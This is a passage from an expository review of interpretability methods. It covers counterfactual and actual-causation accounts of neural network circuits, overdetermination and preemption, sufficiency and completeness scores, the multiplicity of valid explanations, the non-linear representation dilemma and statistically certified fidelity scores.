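Pona and colleagues also prove that, averaged over the noise, their counterfactual actions have the same distribution as ordinary samples in the new situation. Their method therefore changes only which counterfactual is paired with which original. This makes it another choice of coupling, open to the same objection that data cannot settle the choice. Someone must also decide which meaning should carry over. A counterfactual version of a cheerful male surgeon's biography could keep the profession, the mood or both, and each decision can give a different counterfactual.

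## What counterfactual tests show about a circuit

In a deterministic network, running a patch shows exactly what the patched run would have produced. Researchers who present a circuit make a further claim, that its parts cause a behaviour. As Mueller explains, Lewis regarded counterfactual dependence as sufficient for causation but not necessary, and he counted C as a cause of E whenever a chain of dependences links them. Mueller describes two problems that this gap between causation and dependence creates in networks. When several causes are each sufficient for an effect, the effect may not depend on any one of them. And E may not depend on C even when each step in the chain between them depends on the one before.

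### Causes that single patches miss

Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would shatter it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have shattered anyway, and the same is true of Billy. The shattering therefore depends on neither throw, although it would be odd to say that neither caused it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The OR rule for Z and S has the same structure on input 1.

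Redundancy can also be partial. Mueller imagines two neurons that can each push a third almost to its maximum. Together they push it only slightly further, so removing either one has little effect, and a search that tests neurons one at a time would discard both. It is unclear how often this happens. In 2024 Mueller knew of no group of components in a large language model that clearly behaved this way, and thought that components with similar effects usually add to one another, so testing them one at a time would still detect each one.

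Researchers have found a related pattern, preemption, in language models. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's rock hits nothing, but it would have broken the bottle had Suzy not thrown. Backup heads are like Billy's rock in that they take over when other heads are disabled. They are easier to find than simultaneous causes, because a researcher can disable the components already known and see what takes over. With overdetermination, the researcher doesn't know which components to disable together, and there are far too many combinations to try. Mueller recommends denoising as well as noising, and using more varied prompts. For example, if one neuron responds to geography and another to politics, and both promote the names of countries, they may look redundant on a narrow set of questions but not on a broader one.

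### Links that do not add up to a chain

In the standard example of the second problem, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival does not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have been safe without it.

The example network behaves in the same way in its run on input 1:

- Had A been 0, Z would have been 0.
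- Had Z been 0, Y would have been 0.
- Had A been 0, Y would still have been 1.

This happens because the bypass cancels the effect that A has through Z, just as the hiker's ducking cancels the danger from the boulder that prompted it. Mueller cites a condition from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that rules out such cases. Dependence carries through from A to C if A can bring about every value of the middle variable B and every path from A to C runs through B. The example network meets the first requirement but not the second.

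Mueller expects that neurons and attention heads will usually fail the condition, because many paths bypass each one. The entire residual stream at one layer is a bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret as a single variable. Mueller advises reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about only the two nodes it connects.

Samuel Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1 to 3. They built a circuit from sparse autoencoder features, keeping those that affected the final prediction. One feature, in an attention layer, promoted the next item of an ordered list. Nothing in the circuit led to this feature, so the circuit didn't explain how the model detected that the list was ordered.

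Mueller repeated the search, but measured effects on that feature instead of on the prediction. The new circuit contained a plausible series of steps leading to the feature. Features in the first layer responded to particular numbers, those in the second to sequences of numbers in any order, and those in the third to increasing sequences. A parallel series of features went from responding to commas in general to responding to commas in lists of numbers. The original feature turned out to respond mainly to numbers, although it had looked like a general detector of succession.

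The search also returned features for numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the texts Mueller used rather than how the model counts. Including every local dependence would make a circuit too large to understand, but requiring each part to affect the output leaves out earlier influences on those parts. Mueller would keep some local dependences to predict how a model will generalise, and fewer to edit or prune it.

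### A definition of actual causation

One could instead repair the definition of a cause. Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual causation in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the simpler version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome in a particular run if three conditions hold:

1. X was x in that run, and the outcome occurred.
2. There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had taken some other value while the variables in W kept the values they had in the run.
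3. No part of X meets the first two conditions by itself. (X may stand for several variables at once.)

When W is empty, the second condition is ordinary counterfactual dependence. Holding other variables fixed lets the definition identify causes that ordinary dependence misses. In the example network's run on input 1, let W contain only S. If we hold S at 1 and set A to 0, Z and Y both become 0. The input was therefore an actual cause of the output, even though the output is the same on every input.

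The definition also handles preemption. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause. In a network, this means disabling a head while freezing its backups at their original values, much as path patching freezes the other heads. If both rocks hit at once, the pair of throws is the cause under the simplified definition, and each throw is part of it. The 2005 version allows the variables held fixed to be set to values they didn't have in the run, such as Billy not throwing, so each throw is a cause by itself.

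This makes the search much larger. For one of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, the other 143 form about 10⁴³ possible sets W, and testing causes made up of several heads takes even more work. The frozen combinations may also be states that no input produces.

The verdicts also depend on the choice of variables. In a model with only A and Y, the input causes nothing. If a model contains only the boulder, the ducking and the survival, the boulder did not cause the hiker's survival, because a hiker who ducks for no reason still lives. But if we add a variable for whether a boulder reaches the hiker's spot, we can hold that variable fixed while removing the boulder at the top of the hill. The hiker then doesn't duck and dies, so the boulder becomes a cause of the survival, which many people would call the wrong answer.

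Mueller also considers other theories of causation. One treats a cause as something that passes on a conserved quantity, as one billiard ball passes momentum to another, but it is hard to say what that quantity would be in a transformer. Mueller concludes that counterfactual tests remain the most practical option, mainly because researchers can run as many as they like.

### Four scores for one circuit

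Testing a whole circuit at once avoids part of the problem with single components. The post *comparing across possible worlds* divides a network into a candidate circuit and its environment (everything else). It then patches each part in both directions between a clean and a corrupted input, which gives four scores.

| Score | Input of the patched run | Overwritten values | The score is high if |
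|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Corrupted | The circuit gets its clean values | The clean output returns |
| Necessity | Clean | The circuit gets its corrupted values | The clean output disappears |
| Completeness | Corrupted | The environment gets its clean values | The clean output does not return |
| Independence | Clean | The environment gets its corrupted values | The clean output remains |

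Sufficiency and independence tests both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted environment, but they differ in which part the experimenter fixes and which part the network still computes. Their results can differ if the circuit and the environment influence each other.

A simple chain shows this. Let S copy the input A, Z copy S, and Y copy Z. The clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0. Take Z as the circuit and S as its environment. Writing the clean value into Z during the run on 0 makes Y equal 1, so Z is sufficient. But writing the corrupted value into S during the run on 1 makes Z and then Y equal 0, so Z is not independent. The table gives the results for the three possible circuits, with 1 for a pass.

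| Circuit | Sufficiency | Necessity | Completeness | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S and Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last two of the four scores can distinguish a full chain from one of its links. A circuit that contains the entire network has no environment left to patch and passes all four tests, so the scores are informative only about circuits that leave out part of the network.

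The post's own experiment had a similar result. An earlier entry in the same series, *poking and editing the circuits*, starts with two circuits, 34 and 44, that were still tied after input-output tests on a small network. On four inputs, several circuits had perfect sufficiency and necessity scores. Only circuit 34 had the highest completeness score, and it also had the highest independence score.

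That settled which units belong to the circuit but not which connections between them matter. Several versions of circuit 34 have the same units but different connections, and they all had the same scores. Some of these versions aren't contained in one another, so one can't simply choose the smallest. The post suggests that tests on activations may have reached their limit here and proposes examining the weights. A test that overwrites whole units in the full network can't distinguish these versions, because circuits with the same units produce the same runs. Path patching might distinguish them, because it overwrites single connections.

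### Counting the explanations that pass

Ties like this one are common. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. The researchers looked for explanations in two ways.

In the circuit-first approach, researchers removed units and connections and checked whether the remainder still computed XOR. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activity of the remaining units. In the algorithm-first approach, they chose an algorithm and searched for units whose interchange interventions agreed with it in every case. They tried two algorithms. One computes "at least one bit is 1" and "not both bits are 1", then combines the results with AND. The other computes "only the first bit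 is 1" and "only the second bit is 1", then combines them with OR.

| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of the XOR network | 85 circuits with 45,543 interpretations | 159 alignments for two algorithms |
| Median with two units per hidden layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median with five units per hidden layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Both algorithms had perfect alignments. The last two rows come from other networks that learned logic gates. None of these networks had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

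The second column is more worrying because its alignments had already passed every interchange intervention. The circuits in the first column passed only an input-output test, and tests of their internal values could eliminate many of them. It is uncertain whether the counts carry over to large models, but the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

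The example network shows how two algorithms can both fit. With V aligned to Z, the algorithm that outputs 1 only when V equals the input matched every patch, and the second algorithm, which always outputs 1, matched only half. But suppose we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees and align V with

(Z + S)/√2.

The other coordinate, (S − Z)/√2, is 0 on both inputs. Copying the first coordinate from a run on a′ therefore sets both Z and S to a′. They agree, so the output is 1, and the second algorithm now also scores 100%.

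These findings are compatible if each specifies where the copying was done. Copying Z alone disrupts the comparison, but copying what Z and S have in common doesn't. The findings compete only as accounts of which algorithm the network runs. The first then has an advantage because the second leaves out the comparison, an omission that a perfect score doesn't reveal.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also discusses whether a single explanation is needed. Any explanation that works is enough for predicting or controlling a network, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make the same predictions. Finding out what the network is really doing requires stricter criteria. One possible criterion is simplicity, but choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one in these experiments, and it's hard to justify rejecting an entirely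 different explanation because it has one more unit.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

The number of explanations also depends on how freely a researcher may translate a network's activity into an algorithm's variables. Rotations are a modest freedom. The general theory of Geiger and colleagues permits any reversible change of coordinates, however contorted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this much freedom, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, given some further assumptions:

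- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input, so that no two inputs produce the same activations.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The assumptions suggest why the result holds. If the activations still determine the input, a flexible enough map can calculate any variable of the algorithm from them and store it in separate coordinates. Patching those coordinates usually creates a combination that no input produces. The map can send each such combination to activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

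A proof that such a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, and Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting. So they also trained maps of different complexity and tested them on new examples. On a hierarchical equality task, the fit with rotations became much worse in the network's third layer, as in earlier work, but the fit with non-linear maps was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the most complex maps matched the algorithm on more than 80% of interventions.

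The second was the indirect object task. The algorithm picks the answer based on the order of the names. Of the Pythia models they tested, only the two larger ones had learned the task. Non-linear maps could still align the algorithm with models of every size, and the fit was perfect in models with random weights.

Rotations were much better at distinguishing trained models from untrained ones. In the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own and came close to perfect only at the end of training. This is a practical argument for restricting the map, but it doesn't establish that networks store information linearly. There is evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways, which a rotation would miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between a simple map, which may miss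 structure in the network, and a complex one, which may add structure the network doesn't have. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

The freedom had limits in practice. A third algorithm for hierarchical equality, which stores the first object and then computes the answer in one step, stayed near 50% with every map tested. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small, because the information seemed to be present in the network.

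### Claims about activations and claims about concepts

None of this makes the result of an individual patch uncertain. Geiger and colleagues conclude that claims about a network's structure can meet the strictest standards of falsification, because experimenters control its variables exactly. Joshi and colleagues, however, consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverifiable without controlled supervision.

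The disagreement is partly about what patching does. Joshi and colleagues take a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if one layer's activations had come from the prompt "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching carries out only the middle step of Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals, because it changes the layer without inferring the hidden factors behind the original run or holding them fixed. Doing that would require a structural model. They list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

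Geiger and colleagues are right that interventional and counterfactual queries always have the same answer for a deterministic forward pass on a stored prompt, because there are no hidden factors to infer and the code is the structural model.

The objection is much stronger for claims about human concepts. Suppose a direction in the activations separates honest statements from dishonest ones, and the honest examples also happen to be more formal. A researcher can set that direction precisely and observe the effects, but the results will be the same whether the researcher calls the direction "honesty" or "formality". Choosing between the names requires examples in which one property varies and the other stays the same, which is the kind of supervision Joshi and colleagues have in mind. They compare it to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one, which requires a magnet because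 looking and weighing don't reveal the difference. The earlier experiment on BERT is a real example, since a perfect score didn't show whether the network was storing a relation between two words or the words themselves.

Joshi and colleagues also examined how researchers word their conclusions. They had a language model compare the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for each, and seven models repeated the classification. About 53% of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, or 47% if one excuses conventional phrases. The models agreed only moderately with one another, so the figures are rough. The study also treats "the circuit" as counterfactual language, on the top rung of Pearl's ladder. But "the" implies that there is only one circuit, and several could fit the evidence even if a researcher knew the result of every possible patch. As Joshi and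 colleagues say elsewhere in the paper, a failure to rule out alternatives is not a difference between rungs.

### Certifying a score

Whatever a score means, researchers normally estimate it from a sample of patches. Many watch the figure as it comes in, stop when it looks convincing, or test more of the cases where they expect failures. Each of these habits can distort the result. In July 2026 Asiaee proposed a remedy called certified interventional fidelity. It begins by requiring researchers to state which population a score describes:

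θ = the average of q(x, i), with x drawn from D and i drawn from Π.

Here q is the result of one test on a scale from 0 to 1, D is the distribution of inputs and Π is the distribution of interventions. In Asiaee's interchange experiments, the source input is part of the intervention and is independent of the base input. In the patching experiments, D is a distribution over pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, so it includes the rule for pairing them. In both kinds of experiment, changing the pairing rule defines a different θ.

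If a researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, a standard inequality limits the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample average differs from θ by no more than

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

At 95% confidence, 738 tests give a margin of error of 0.05, and about 18,400 give a margin of 0.01. This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look favourable. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that hold at every sample size at once. In one version, a separate imaginary gambler bets against each possible value of θ as the results arrive. If a gambler's money ever grows twentyfold, the researcher can reject that value with 95% confidence. When the results vary little, this takes far fewer tests than the simpler method, often 10 to 30 times fewer. Researchers may also run more tests where failure is likely, provided that they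 give those tests less weight in the average.

Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits and compressed one of its layers from 512 units to 256. Each test compared the original and compressed networks on one image while some of the remaining units took their values from another image. One compressed version kept the units whose activity varied most. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, it agreed with the original 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. With a 50% chance, they agreed only 69% of the time. A report that the compressed network is faithful would therefore mean little without the rule for swapping units.

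In GPT-2 small, Asiaee tested circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads on the indirect object task. Each circuit's score was the share of the clean behaviour that returned when its clean values were put into a corrupted run, capped at 100%. This tests sufficiency but not the other three properties. All five circuits recovered between 95.9% and 97.2%, and the method certified at least 95% for each of them in under 1,600 tests. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score, which the method solves, from identifying the right explanation, which it leaves open. Here, the certificate is the same for all five circuits, so it does not show which one is the right explanation.
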